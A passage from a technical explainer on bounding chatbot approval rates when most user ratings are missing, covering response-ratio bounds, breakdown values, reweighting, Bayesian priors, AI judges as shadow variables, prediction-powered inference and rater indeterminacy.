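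With these click rates, the approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 89%. So an analyst who wants to assume that users who disapprove are more likely to leave a rating needs a reason to think that disapproval is more intense than approval. Knowing that angry people click is not enough. Disapproval may be more intense for an assistant that people expect to work, since success is unremarkable and failure wastes their time. This seems less likely for a chatbot that writes poems or tells jokes, where a dull answer does the user almost no harm.

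The example also shows that the response ratio k depends on the model as well as on users' habits. Users in both columns click at the same rates when they feel the same way, yet k is six times as large for one model as for the other. A developer who measures k for one model cannot safely assume the same value for the next.

### A limit on the gap between rated and unrated outputs

Some analysts may find it easier to think about the missing verdicts directly. Rearranging the basic equation gives

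θ = a + (1 − p)(u − a).

If approval among the unrated differs from approval among the rated by at most δ, the overall approval rate differs from a by at most (1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, the interval for the feedback button is 0.70 ± 0.096, or 0.604 to 0.796. For the panel, it is 0.79 to 0.81.

Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, developed this approach for wages. They measure the gap by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the observed and the missing values. The distance is 0 when the missing and observed values have the same distribution within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics. A limit of 1 allows any distribution of missing values and so gives the worst-case bounds. For two-valued outcomes, a limit on the distance limits the difference between two probabilities, as *Assessing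 Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) notes for a related problem in causal inference.

Kline and Santos also interpret the limit more intuitively as the share of the missing population that the observed data may fail to represent. For the feedback button, a limit of 10% would mean that 90% of the unrated conversations have the same 70% approval as the rated ones, while users could approve of any share of the other 10%, from none to all. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is a stronger assumption than u lying within 0.1 of a. Approval among the unrated would be 0.63 if users approved of none of that 10% and 0.73 if they approved of all of it. The overall approval rate then lies between 0.633 and 0.729, an interval half as wide as the one obtained by assuming only that u is within 0.1 of a. An analyst who writes "a 10% departure" should specify which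 meaning they intend.

A gap of δ = 0.1 is quite restrictive for the feedback button. An approval rate of 0.796 requires disapproving users to be 1.67 times as likely to rate as approving ones, and a rate of 0.604 requires approving users to be 1.53 times as likely. A δ of 0.1 is therefore too small for anyone who thinks disapproving users might be three times as likely to rate.

The gap can be measured when somebody has a record of the missing values. Kline and Santos had such a record for 15,027 men in a 1973 American survey, because the data included earnings from tax files. About 7% of the men gave no valid answer about their earnings, and those with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to answer. In the researchers' middle model, the distance between the observed and missing earnings varied across 35 demographic groups from 0.02 to 0.17, with a median of 0.05. A more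 flexible model put the largest distance at 0.67, though they suspected that it fitted noise. We can infer little from this survey about chatbot users who don't leave a rating, especially when 96% of the ratings are missing rather than 7%. But the study shows that the gap can differ greatly between groups in the same survey.

The next table orders the assumptions by the width of the interval each gives for the feedback button. They aren't strictly nested, since an analyst can accept a direction without a limit on k, or a limit without a direction.

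| Assumption | Feedback button | Rating panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028–0.988 | 0.72–0.82 |
| k between 1/5 and 5 | 0.318–0.921 | 0.72–0.82 |
| k at least 1 | 0.70–0.988 | 0.80–0.82 |
| k between 1 and 5 | 0.70–0.921 | 0.80–0.82 |
| u within 0.1 of a | 0.604–0.796 | 0.79–0.81 |
| k = 1, so u = a | 0.70 | 0.80 |

### How wrong the assumption can be before a claim fails

It is hard to defend 5 as a limit on the response ratio rather than 4 or 8. An analyst can avoid choosing a limit by starting from the claim and calculating the breakdown value, the weakest departure from an assumption at which the claim no longer follows. For a claim that the approval rate exceeds a threshold t, setting θ = t in the odds formula gives

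k* = odds(t)/odds(a).

The claim holds if k is greater than k*. For the claim that a majority approves, odds(0.5) is 1, so k* = 1/2.33, or 0.43. A majority approves if approving users are less than 2.33 times as likely to rate as disapproving users. At exactly 2.33 times, users are evenly split, and above that a majority disapproves.

On the other scale, the majority claim fails when approval is about 21 points lower among the unrated than among the rated, at 49% versus 70%. Both breakdown values describe the same hypothetical population, so an analyst can report whichever is easier for readers to judge.

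A higher threshold leaves less room for error. The claim that more than 60% of users approve fails once approving users are 1.56 times as likely to rate as disapproving users. The claim that more than 75% approve is true only if disapproving users are at least 1.29 times as likely to rate as approving users, so anyone who makes it from the feedback-button data is relying on that difference in rating rates.

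For the panel, the worst-case bounds did not settle whether approval exceeded 75%. That claim fails only if raters would have approved of 30 or fewer of the 100 unrated outputs, compared with 80% of those they did rate. At 30, raters would have returned verdicts on 96% of the outputs they approved of and 72% of those they didn't, a response ratio of 3/4. The number of unrated outputs that raters would have approved of is probably easier to judge than the ratio, because a developer can read the 100 outputs and ask whether they look that bad.

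Kline and Santos used breakdown values to check a well-known finding that the earnings advantage from an extra year of schooling rose in the United States between 1980 and 1990. Weekly earnings were missing for 19% of the men in their 1980 census sample and 23% in 1990. They could reject the hypothesis of no change until they allowed a distance of 0.175 between observed and missing earnings. A distance of just 0.05 was enough to undermine the finding that the pattern had changed again by 2000. They compare a breakdown value to a p-value because readers can judge either by their own standard instead of accepting the researcher's.

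Two analysts who disagree about users can use the same breakdown value. If one thinks k is probably around 3 and the other thinks it could be 1/2, both should accept that a majority approves. If the second thinks k could be as low as 1/4, their disagreement affects the conclusion, and to settle it they would need to know whether k is above the breakdown value.

### Reweighting by topic

The usual way to get a single estimate is to reweight the ratings by topic, as in the earlier calculation that gave 81% for the feedback button. This assumes that k = 1 within each topic. Kline and Santos say the popularity of this kind of assumption "owes more to convenience than plausibility". Doubly robust estimators, which combine these weights with predictions of the missing verdicts, usually make the same assumption.

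The overall response ratio can differ from 1 even when k is set to 1 within each topic. An approval rate of 81% implies an overall ratio of 1.83, and the excess over 1 is due entirely to differences between the two topics.

An analyst can also allow for selection within topics by limiting k there instead of fixing it at 1. If k lies between 1/2 and 2 in each topic, approval is between 48% and 79% for programming and between 74% and 92% for everything else. Weighting these limits by the topics' shares of conversations gives an overall approval rate between 68.8% and 89.3%. Applying the same limit to the overall ratio, without splitting the data by topic, gives 53.8% to 82.4%. Splitting by topic raises and narrows the interval here because the analyst assumes something about each topic, whereas it could not narrow the worst-case bounds.

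These two intervals come from different assumptions, neither of which implies the other. If disapproving users are twice as likely to rate within each topic, they are about 3.6 times as likely overall, because the difference between topics adds to the difference within them. The majority claim is also harder to overturn for an analyst who is more confident about behaviour within topics. It fails only when approving users are about 4.6 times as likely to rate within each topic, compared with 2.33 times overall.

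Finer topics may make the assumption more believable, since users asking for help with the same error message have more in common than all programmers do, but they also leave fewer ratings in each group. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking whether the estimate changes as the topics become finer, which would suggest that the broader topics mixed users who leave ratings at different rates. They describe stability as "a proxy, not a proof". If annoyed users were twice as likely as others to leave a rating in every topic, however narrow, splitting the topics further could leave the estimate stable but still wrong.

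### Prior information about response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan's preferred method gives a single estimate without assuming that k = 1. They group conversations into topics by text similarity, then fit a Bayesian model in which each topic has its own approval rate, its own chance that a satisfied user clicks and its own response ratio. The ratings alone cannot determine all three, so the model needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The default prior centres the satisfied user's chance of clicking on 7% and the response ratio on 2.5. It is fairly loose: one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6 either way for the chance of clicking and 1.8 for the ratio. The prior on the approval rate is weak.

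The simulation described earlier used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four chatbot replies to each prompt. Morandi and Viswanathan took 5,000 prompts and counted a reply as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, which made the "true" rate 62.5%. In each topic, simulated satisfied users had a base chance of clicking between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users were more likely to click, by a factor between 1 and a maximum the researchers varied. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

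| Largest response ratio in any topic | Raw mean | Reweighted by topic | Topic-level model, weak priors | Topic-level model, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The 4 to 13 point range for informed priors covers all four settings, but the 22 to 33 point range for weak priors covers only the setting with a maximum ratio of 10. The abstract gives 25 to 43 points for the raw mean, but the detailed results start at 2.5, so the 25 may be a typo for 2.5.

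As the theory predicts, topic reweighting was almost exactly right when users' clicks depended only on the topic, but it removed only about a third of the raw mean's error when dissatisfied users were also more likely to click within topics. A Bayesian version of the same assumption also understated the uncertainty. Over 50 simulations with a maximum ratio of 10, its 95% intervals had a median width of about 6 points and never contained the true rate. The intervals from the model with informed priors contained it every time, but their median width was 40 points. An analyst who reported only that model's central estimate would omit most of its information about uncertainty.

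Analysts could not have identified the better model from its fit to the observed ratings. The version that assumed k = 1 within topics had an error of 26 points and the version with informed priors had an error of 8, yet the two scored almost the same on a standard test of held-out prediction. Morandi and Viswanathan warn that analysts who choose a correction this way may well choose the wrong one.

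The simulation favoured the informed priors. The simulated users' base chance of clicking averaged 7%, the centre of the prior. Dissatisfied users were never less likely to click than satisfied ones, so the test did not cover anything like the niche model above. Even at a ratio of 1, the edge of the range tested, the informed model did worse than the raw mean because its prior assumed a bias that was not there. Clicks also depended only on the topic and the verdict, as the model assumes, and the simulated users always rated honestly. The researchers discarded the 49% of replies that their software could not assign to a topic, but a developer who wants the approval rate for all conversations would have to account for those too. And since the researchers treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, the experiment tests whether the method recovers GPT-4's opinion from a biased sample of it. Morandi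 and Viswanathan make this last point themselves, and leave a test on a labelled production system to future work.

Their advice for a new product has a more basic problem. They suggest centring the prior for the response ratio on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, which is 1/odds(a). Putting this value into the odds formula always gives odds(θ) = 1, so the centre of the prior corresponds to 50% approval whether 95% or 20% of the ratings are positive. For the feedback button, the recommended centre is 1,200/2,800, or 0.43, which is also the breakdown value for the majority claim.

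Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the shortcut assumes a quality of about 50%, but deny that it is circular, arguing that the prior is wide enough to absorb the error. Their own example doesn't support this. For a dashboard with twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, they calculate that true quality between 30% and 70% would imply a response ratio between 0.9 and 4.7, which they say is comfortably within one standard deviation. But one standard deviation, a factor of 1.8 either side of 2, covers only 1.1 to 3.6. The simulation was also an easy test of the shortcut, since its "true" rate was not far from 50%.

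They also argue that the priors can carry over from one version of a model to the next, because they describe how people use the buttons and not how good the model is. If that were true, a developer could measure the response ratio once and use it to correct every later dashboard. But the ratio can change if a new version makes users angry where the old one mildly disappointed them, even if their clicking habits stay the same.

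Morandi and Viswanathan cite a production case whose "true" quality of 83% is the method's own estimate, which nobody checked against ground truth, so the case does not fill the gap in the evidence. It comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which inventors release to stop others from patenting an idea. By the odds formula, correcting an observed approval rate of 34% to 83% requires dissatisfied users to have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If they were only three times as likely, the corrected rate would be 61%.

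## Using an AI judge's scores of the unrated outputs

So far, every limit on the response ratio has come from an analyst's beliefs about users. But a developer often still has transcripts of the unrated conversations. An AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, can read all 100,000 feedback-button transcripts and mark each one yes or no for whether the user probably approved.

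Suppose the judge gives a yes to 80% of the conversations with a thumbs-up, 30% of those with a thumbs-down and 70% of those without a rating. The judge makes too many mistakes for us to count each yes as an approval, which would give an approval rate of 69.8%. If its error rates were the same on unrated conversations as on rated ones, this method would give 80% for a model that every user approved of and 30% for one that nobody approved of.

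Chen and colleagues use the judge's score as a weak shadow variable, not as a substitute rating. A weak shadow variable is a recorded signal about the verdict that gives no further information about whether the user left a rating once the verdict and recorded features are known. The judge can be inaccurate, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to who leaves a rating.

### The exclusion assumption

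Let Y be the user's verdict, X the recorded features of the conversation, F the judge's score and R an indicator that equals 1 if the user left a rating and 0 otherwise. The exclusion assumption is

F ⊥ R | Y, X,

which means that F and R are independent among conversations with the same verdict and features. For example, take all the users who disapproved of a programming conversation. Some clicked thumbs-down and others clicked nothing. Under exclusion, the judge gives a yes to the same share of both groups.

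The assumption allows ratings to be missing not at random, because users who disapprove can be more likely to click than users who approve. A judge that always matched the user's verdict would satisfy the assumption automatically.

Exclusion can fail even if users never see the judge's score, because the score and the click can have a common cause. An earlier version of the paper argued that exclusion holds in most applications because users don't see the score. But a furious user may be more likely to click thumbs-down than a mildly disappointed one, and may also type "this is useless", which makes a no from the judge more likely. In the rating panel, raters may skip long replies. If the judge tends to favour long replies, it will give more yeses to the unrated outputs than to rated ones with the same verdict. The developer can fix this by recording length and comparing replies of similar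 length. Anger is harder to adjust for because it is part of the evidence the judge uses to infer the verdict.

Machine-learning researchers call the same structure label shift. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) defines it as two datasets differing in how common each label is but not in the distribution of features within each label. Here the datasets are the rated and unrated outputs, the label is the verdict and the feature is the judge's score.

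### One equation for each judge score

These are the counts for the feedback button.

| | Judge gives a yes | Judge gives a no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 2,240 | 560 | 2,800 |
| Thumbs-down | 360 | 840 | 1,200 |
| Unrated | 67,200 | 28,800 | 96,000 |

The unknowns are the response odds. Let w₁ be the number of unrated conversations for each rated one among users who approve, and w₀ the same number among users who disapprove. Under exclusion, these odds don't depend on the judge's score. The 2,240 conversations with a thumbs-up and a yes therefore stand for 2,240w₁ unrated conversations whose users approved and which also have a yes. Adding the conversations whose users disapproved must give the 67,200 unrated yeses, and the same reasoning applies to the noes:

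2,240w₁ + 360w₀ = 67,200

560w₁ + 840w₀ = 28,800.

The solution is w₁ = 27.4 and w₀ = 16, so users approved of 76,800 of the unrated conversations and disapproved of 19,200. The approval rate among the unrated conversations is 80%, and the overall approval rate is 0.028 + 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.796.

For a yes/no judge there is a shortcut. Let s₁ be the share of approved outputs that receive a yes, s₀ the share of disapproved outputs that receive one, and q the share of unrated outputs that receive one. Then

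u = (q − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀) = (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.80.

The solution also gives the response ratio k, so the exclusion assumption replaces the earlier assumption about k. About 5.9% of users who disapproved left a rating, compared with 3.5% of users who approved, so k is 1.67.

The records can occasionally contradict exclusion. They would if the judge gave a yes to 90% of the unrated conversations, because under exclusion it gives a yes to only 80% of approved conversations and to even fewer disapproved ones. A share between 30% and 80% is consistent with exclusion but doesn't confirm it.

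The same method applies to the panel. Suppose the judge has the same 80% and 30% rates on the 900 rated outputs and gives a yes to 55 of the 100 unrated ones. Then u is 0.50 and the approval rate is 0.77. Each extra yes from the judge on the unrated outputs raises u by 0.02 but the approval rate by only 0.002, because the unrated outputs are a tenth of the total.

For ratings from 1 to M, let α(f, y) be the share of all outputs that have judge score f and rating y, and β(f) the share that have score f and no rating. Both are in the records. The response odds w(y) must satisfy

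Σ_y α(f, y)w(y) = β(f) for every judge score f, with every w(y) ≥ 0.

The mean rating over all outputs is

Σ_f Σ_y y α(f, y)[1 + w(y)],

because each rated output counts once for itself and w(y) times for the unrated outputs it stands for. Finding the smallest and largest values of this sum under the constraints is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Replacing y in the sum with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval gives the approval rate. With recorded features, the analyst solves the program separately for each group and averages the answers, weighted by group size.

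Using the judge's scores can never widen the interval. Without them, the only constraint is the sum of the two feedback-button equations, 2,800w₁ + 1,200w₀ = 96,000, which allows every approval rate from 0.028 to 0.988. The scores split this sum into two equations, and the extra equation can only rule out approval rates.

In a finite sample, estimation errors can leave the equations with no exact solution. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize violations of the equations instead of forbidding them, and use subsampling to calculate confidence intervals.

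### When the judge's error rates differ among the unrated

The single value of 0.796 depends on the judge having exactly the same error rates on rated and unrated conversations. Suppose that each rate could differ by up to 0.05 among the unrated. The judge would then give a yes to between 75% and 85% of approved conversations and between 25% and 35% of disapproved ones. Approval is highest when both rates are at their lowest, since it then takes more approved conversations to produce the same 70% of yeses:

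u = (0.70 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.90.

It is lowest when both rates are at their highest:

u = (0.70 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35) = 0.70.

The approval rate is therefore between 0.700, which is the dashboard's figure, and 0.892. This interval is 19 points wide, compared with 96 without the judge, and still supports the claim that a majority approves.

If each rate can differ by ε, the approval rate can move by

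(1 − p)ε/(s₁ − s₀)

in either direction, until u reaches 0 or 1. The denominator is the judge's ability to separate approved from disapproved outputs. Imagine a weaker judge that gives a yes to 60% of approved conversations, 50% of disapproved ones and 58% of unrated ones. Under exact exclusion it gives the same answer as before, since (0.58 − 0.50)/(0.60 − 0.50) is also 0.80. But if its rates can differ by the same 0.05, the approval rate could be anywhere from 0.316 to 0.988. A judge that gave a yes equally often to approved and disapproved conversations would leave the worst-case bounds unchanged, because its two equations would repeat each other.

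Chen and colleagues relax exclusion with a sensitivity parameter, ρ. They let the response odds for a given verdict vary with the judge's score, but the ratio of the odds at any one score to the overall odds for that verdict must stay between 1/ρ and ρ. Setting ρ = 1 restores exact exclusion, and larger values allow bigger violations. The problem remains a linear program, with an extra unknown for each combination of score and verdict.

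For the feedback button, this band gives the following intervals.

| ρ | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.796 |
| 1.1 | 0.756–0.837 |
| 1.25 | 0.699–0.894 |
| 2 | 0.348–0.988 |

With a ρ of 1.25, the judge's yes rate among the unrated can be anywhere from 75% to 84% for approved conversations and from 24% to 37.5% for disapproved ones. These ranges are close to those allowed by the allowance of 0.05 and give almost the same interval. The breakdown value for the majority claim is about 1.74, above which the records are consistent with a majority who disapprove.

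An analyst cannot determine ρ from the ratings and scores, because checking the judge's error rates on unrated conversations requires their users' verdicts. The analyst can still consider what might make the rates differ, and how strong the effect would have to be to reach 1.74.

### How a thumb hides the strength of an opinion

Exclusion can fail badly, as the two invented chatbots from the discussion of U-shaped response show. Their delighted and angry users rated far more often than everyone else.

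Suppose an AI judge gives a yes to 90% of conversations with delighted users, 70% with content users, 50% with mildly disappointed users and 10% with angry users. Its scores are clearly related to satisfaction, and users never see them.

| | Broadly liked model | Niche model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's yes share, thumbs-up | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Judge's yes share, thumbs-down | 13.3% | 28.0% |
| Judge's yes share, unrated | 66.1% | 60.0% |
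| Approval rate if exclusion held | 73% | 53% |
| True approval rate | 80% | 40% |

The judge's scores bring both estimates closer to the truth than the dashboard's 70%, but an analyst using them would still wrongly conclude that a majority approves of the niche model. Thumbs-down ratings come mostly from angry users, whose transcripts the judge easily recognizes as bad, while unrated disapprovals come mostly from mildly disappointed users, whose transcripts look better. Among users who disapprove of the niche model, the judge gives a yes to 28% of the rated conversations but 46% of the unrated ones. An allowance of 0.05, which would have given an interval of 45% to 61%, would not have covered this difference.

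Exclusion fails here because a thumbs-down can mean either fury or mild disappointment. If the chatbot had used a four-point scale with one point for each feeling, exclusion would hold exactly, because in this example users with the same feeling are equally likely to rate, whatever the judge's score.

But then there would be four unknown response odds and only two equations, one for yes and one for no. The niche model's approval rate could be anywhere from 27% to 83%. The unrated conversations would come from a mix of delighted and mildly disappointed users at the lower end, and a mix of content and angry users at the upper end. Either mix would give the judge's 60% of yeses. The interval for the broadly liked model is 41% to 93%. Both intervals contain the true approval rates, whereas the single values from the thumbs were wrong.

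A finer rating scale makes exclusion more believable because it records more of what drives both the click and the score, but it also adds unknowns. With five-star ratings, a judge needs at least five different scores to identify all five response odds, and no star level's pattern of scores can be a mixture of the other levels' patterns. Statisticians call this condition completeness, and the classical shadow-variable method needs it to produce a single estimate. Chen and colleagues call their shadow variable "weak" because they drop the condition and accept an interval.

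Completeness can fail in practice even when the judge uses as many scores as the users. The earlier version of the paper used GPT-4o-mini to score customer-service dialogues from 1 to 5 and measured how close the equations came to repeating each other. The condition number, which measures how much a small error in the data can change the solution, was between 4,500 and 20,000, so a single estimate would be very unstable. The condition number was this high partly because only two of the 3,300 dialogues had a one-star rating, which left almost no data on how the judge scores such dialogues.

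The mean can sometimes be identified without completeness. If the judge's yes share rose by the same amount with each extra star, its average over the unrated outputs would determine their mean rating, even though many distributions of stars would be consistent with that average.

### The JD.com experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues from the online retailer JD.com. Independent annotators had rated customer satisfaction in every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true mean. About 69% of the dialogues received a 4 and 22% received a 3.

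The researchers then simulated which ratings would be missing. They randomly assigned each dialogue one of about 2,000 personas, each a summary of a real person based on their answers to a long survey. They asked a language model to estimate the probability that this person would leave a rating after the dialogue, then kept the rating with that probability. They did this with GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4-20-Reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.2.

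Chen and colleagues wrote 12 families of prompts for the judge, one for each pairing of three perspectives with four ratings. The judge took the perspective of the assigned persona (a "digital twin" of the customer), a typical customer or a neutral service auditor. Three of the ratings were scores from 1 to 5 for the overall interaction, whether the customer's goal was met, and how well the system handled the request. The fourth was a yes or no on whether the issue was resolved. The researchers combined the 12 families with three judge models and the three models that simulated missing ratings, and redrew the missing ratings 100 times for each of the 108 combinations.

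The judge's scores narrowed the average interval for the mean rating from 2.05 stars to 0.23, a reduction of about 89%. The midpoint of the interval missed the true mean by 0.06 stars on average. For every pairing of judge model and response model, the midpoint's error was 26% to 49% smaller than that of the best competing single estimate. The average error is about half the distance from the midpoint to the end of an average interval, so a typical interval would contain the true mean, but these averages don't show how often an interval missed it.

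A good prompt must produce scores related to the rating (relevance). Its scores must also be similar for rated and unrated dialogues that would receive the same star rating (exclusion). Chen and colleagues measured relevance as the rank correlation between the score and the rating. They tested exclusion by checking whether the score was related to a dialogue being rated or unrated, with the star rating held fixed. The table gives the share of model pairings in which this test did not reject exclusion. Its first two rows group prompts by perspective and the others by question, so the groups overlap.

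| Prompt group | Correlation with rating | Exclusion not rejected | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin of the customer | 0.364 | 48% | 0.255 |
| Service auditor | 0.310 | 85% | 0.222 |
| Overall rating, 1–5 | 0.353 | 56% | 0.196 |
| Goal completion, 1–5 | 0.341 | 78% | 0.307 |
| Issue resolved, yes or no | 0.308 | 93% | 0.162 |

Scores from the prompts that most closely imitated the customer correlated most strongly with the ratings but were the most likely to fail the exclusion test. This fits the example of the angry user, since scores that reflect a customer's mood may also reflect what makes that customer leave a rating. Chen and colleagues recommend asking the judge impersonal, factual questions, such as whether the issue was resolved.

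The interval widths are harder to explain. The yes/no prompts gave the narrowest intervals even though they had the lowest correlation and supplied only two equations for five star levels. The goal-completion scores did well on exclusion but gave the widest intervals. Chen and colleagues note that correlation alone does not determine how much a judge narrows the interval. If exclusion fails, a narrow interval is not a reason to prefer a judge, because the interval may miss the true value.

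A test can miss a real violation of exclusion, so failing to reject exclusion is weak evidence that it holds. Chen and colleagues also took dialogues with the same star rating and compared the simulated chances of leaving a rating across judge scores. The average gap was less than five percentage points for every prompt family. This result is more reassuring than the tests, though it comes from simulated customers.

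### What the simulation cannot show

The experiment does not test whether exclusion holds for real users, because no customer decided whether to leave a rating. Instead, a language model estimated each chance of responding from the same transcript that the judge read. Whether real customers leave a rating also depends on things outside the transcript, such as whether a promised refund arrived.

Assigning personas at random also removed one way for exclusion to fail, because the persona deciding whether to leave a rating had no connection to the person who wrote the messages. In a real service, the kind of person and the kind of conversation are related. For example, some customers might write curtly and rarely leave ratings, and the judge might wrongly score curtness as dissatisfaction. Its scores would then be lower among the unrated, even for customers with the same verdict.

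The true ratings came from annotators who read the dialogues, not from the customers. An AI judge reading the same text may agree with the annotators more than it would with the customers. This would make its scores look more informative than they would be in practice.

The response rate was also much higher than a chatbot developer could expect. Without a judge, the interval's width on a five-star scale is 4(1 − p), so a width of 2.05 means the simulated customers rated about 49% of dialogues, while the Google developers rated 2% of their conversations. With so few ratings, an analyst has less evidence about the judge's error rates and must apply those rates to many more unrated outputs.

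The headline figure has also changed since the earlier version of the paper, which reported that the judge narrowed the interval by 75–83%, from 1.46 stars to between 0.25 and 0.37. In that experiment, a dialogue's chance of keeping its rating depended only on its stars, so exclusion held by design. The current experiment is a harder test because exclusion can fail. But much of the rise to 89% comes from a wider interval without the judge, now 2.05 stars. Measured against that width, the earlier intervals would already have been 82–88% narrower.

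### Why prediction-powered inference needs randomly chosen ratings

Prediction-powered inference is a popular alternative that also combines a few human ratings with many machine scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in the paper of that name. The analyst averages the judge's scores on the unrated outputs, then corrects that average by the judge's mean error on the rated ones:

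estimate = mean score of the unrated + (mean verdict of the rated − mean score of the rated).

For the feedback button, the judge gives a yes to 65% of the rated conversations (2,600 of 4,000), five points below the users' approval rate of 70%. The judge gives a yes to 70% of the unrated conversations, so adding the same five points gives an estimate of 75% for them, compared with 79.6% under exclusion.

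Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same for rated and unrated outputs. Exclusion instead assumes that the judge's error rate on approved outputs is the same in both groups, and so is its error rate on disapproved outputs. This judge says yes too rarely to approved conversations and too often to disapproved ones, so its average error depends on the share that are approved. Under exclusion, 80% of the unrated conversations are approved and the judge underestimates that share by ten points, twice its average error on the rated conversations.

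This problem disappears if a developer chooses the rated outputs at random, because the rated and unrated outputs then differ only by chance in their mix of verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for a yes/no judge, the estimate is correct on average at any sample size when the outputs with human verdicts and the outputs with only scores are independent samples from the same population. With random selection, the judge's scores are used to reduce sampling error and don't need to correct for who chose to leave a rating.

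*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) writes the estimator as the plain average of the ratings minus the difference between the judge's average scores on the rated and unrated outputs. When ratings are missing completely at random, the expected value of that difference is zero. For the feedback button, the difference is five points. With 4,000 randomly chosen ratings, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.5 points, so the judge's scores show that the users who rated were not a random sample.

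*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tests the method when the chance of having a label depends on the outcome. In a simulation with house prices, homes above a price cut-off were two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price as cheaper homes. Both ordinary estimates and those from prediction-powered inference were biased, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Prediction-powered inference also did poorly in the earlier version of the JD.com experiment, where it missed the true mean by about 0.09 stars on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the midpoint of the shadow-variable interval.

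Some versions of prediction-powered inference allow the rated and unrated outputs to differ in their recorded features. Angelopoulos and colleagues reweight the rated outputs to match the features of the target population, but they assume that the weights are known and that outputs with the same features have the same distribution of verdicts in both groups. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more general differences in features. These methods can correct for users rating some topics more often than others, but not for users leaving a rating because of the verdict itself.

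The rating panel comes much closer to meeting the requirements of prediction-powered inference, because the developer drew its 1,000 outputs at random. If raters had returned all 1,000 verdicts, the developer could combine them with the judge's scores on a million other outputs to get a more precise estimate. With 100 verdicts missing, the extra scores still reduce sampling error, but the interval remains 10 points wide without an assumption about those 100 outputs.

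## When the ratings themselves can be wrong

The bounds so far assume that every recorded rating is correct. Whether a rating can be wrong depends on whose approval the rate describes. In the feedback-button example, the rate describes users' own approval, and users can hardly be mistaken about whether they approve. Only the recorded rating can be wrong, for instance when a user accidentally taps the wrong button.

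For the rating panel, whether a rating can be wrong depends on what the approval rate means. If it means the share of outputs that hired raters approve of, each rater's verdict is right by definition, and two raters who disagree just have different opinions. But a developer may want the adjudicated verdict, the one that experts would settle on after checking the facts and applying a written standard. The experts would count it as an error if a rater in a hurry approved a reply that cites an invented court case.

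Two rates describe a rater's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly approved outputs that the rater marks approved, and specificity is the share of truly disapproved outputs that the rater marks disapproved. Low sensitivity makes a model look worse than it is, and low specificity makes it look better.

### When a rater could defend more than one answer

Some outputs have no single correct verdict. For example, a reply might answer the question accurately but take two pages, and a careful rater could defend either approving or disapproving of it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They point out that many rating tasks still use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one answer.

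An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates genuine differences in how raters interpret a task from careless errors and from the effect of having to choose. For a given output, let g list the shares of raters who would, on reflection, accept only "approve", only "disapprove", or both. A matrix E gives the chances that carelessness changes one of these sets into another, and a matrix F gives the chances that a rater who accepts a set picks each answer in it. The distribution of recorded answers is then

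o = FEg.

The developer sees o but wants to know g. Even if raters are never careless, o does not determine g. Here are two ways the panel's 900 rated outputs could have received 720 approvals.

| | Raters split evenly when unsure | Raters approve when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Only approval is defensible | 630 | 540 |
| Either answer is defensible | 180 | 180 |
| Only disapproval is defensible | 90 | 180 |
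| Recorded approvals | 630 + 90 = 720 | 540 + 180 = 720 |

The raters make no mistakes in either column. If an output counts as approved whenever approval is defensible, the approval rate among rated outputs is 90% in the first column and 80% in the second. If it counts only when disapproval is indefensible, the rates are 70% and 60%, respectively.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that the recorded answers determine g only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each set of acceptable answers has its own option. For a yes/no question, adding a third option for "either answer is reasonable" would be enough. Otherwise, the analyst needs an assumption about what unsure raters do. In a study of online comments, the researchers kept the recorded answers fixed and varied the chance that a rater who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5's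 decisions were the most consistent with the human raters' when this chance was 20% or less, but Mistral Small's were the most consistent when it was 30% or more.

The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. When Guerdan and colleagues chose judges by agreement with forced-choice ratings, those judges performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using every answer that raters found reasonable. Simulations in the earlier version suggest that careless errors matter more for estimating an approval rate than for choosing a judge. The errors significantly affected estimates of how common a property was among the outputs, but had only a modest effect on which judge looked best.

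A developer therefore has to decide how to count outputs with two defensible verdicts before measuring rater error. The rest of this section assumes the developer has done so and that each output has one true verdict.

### Why agreeing AI judges do not settle the approval rate

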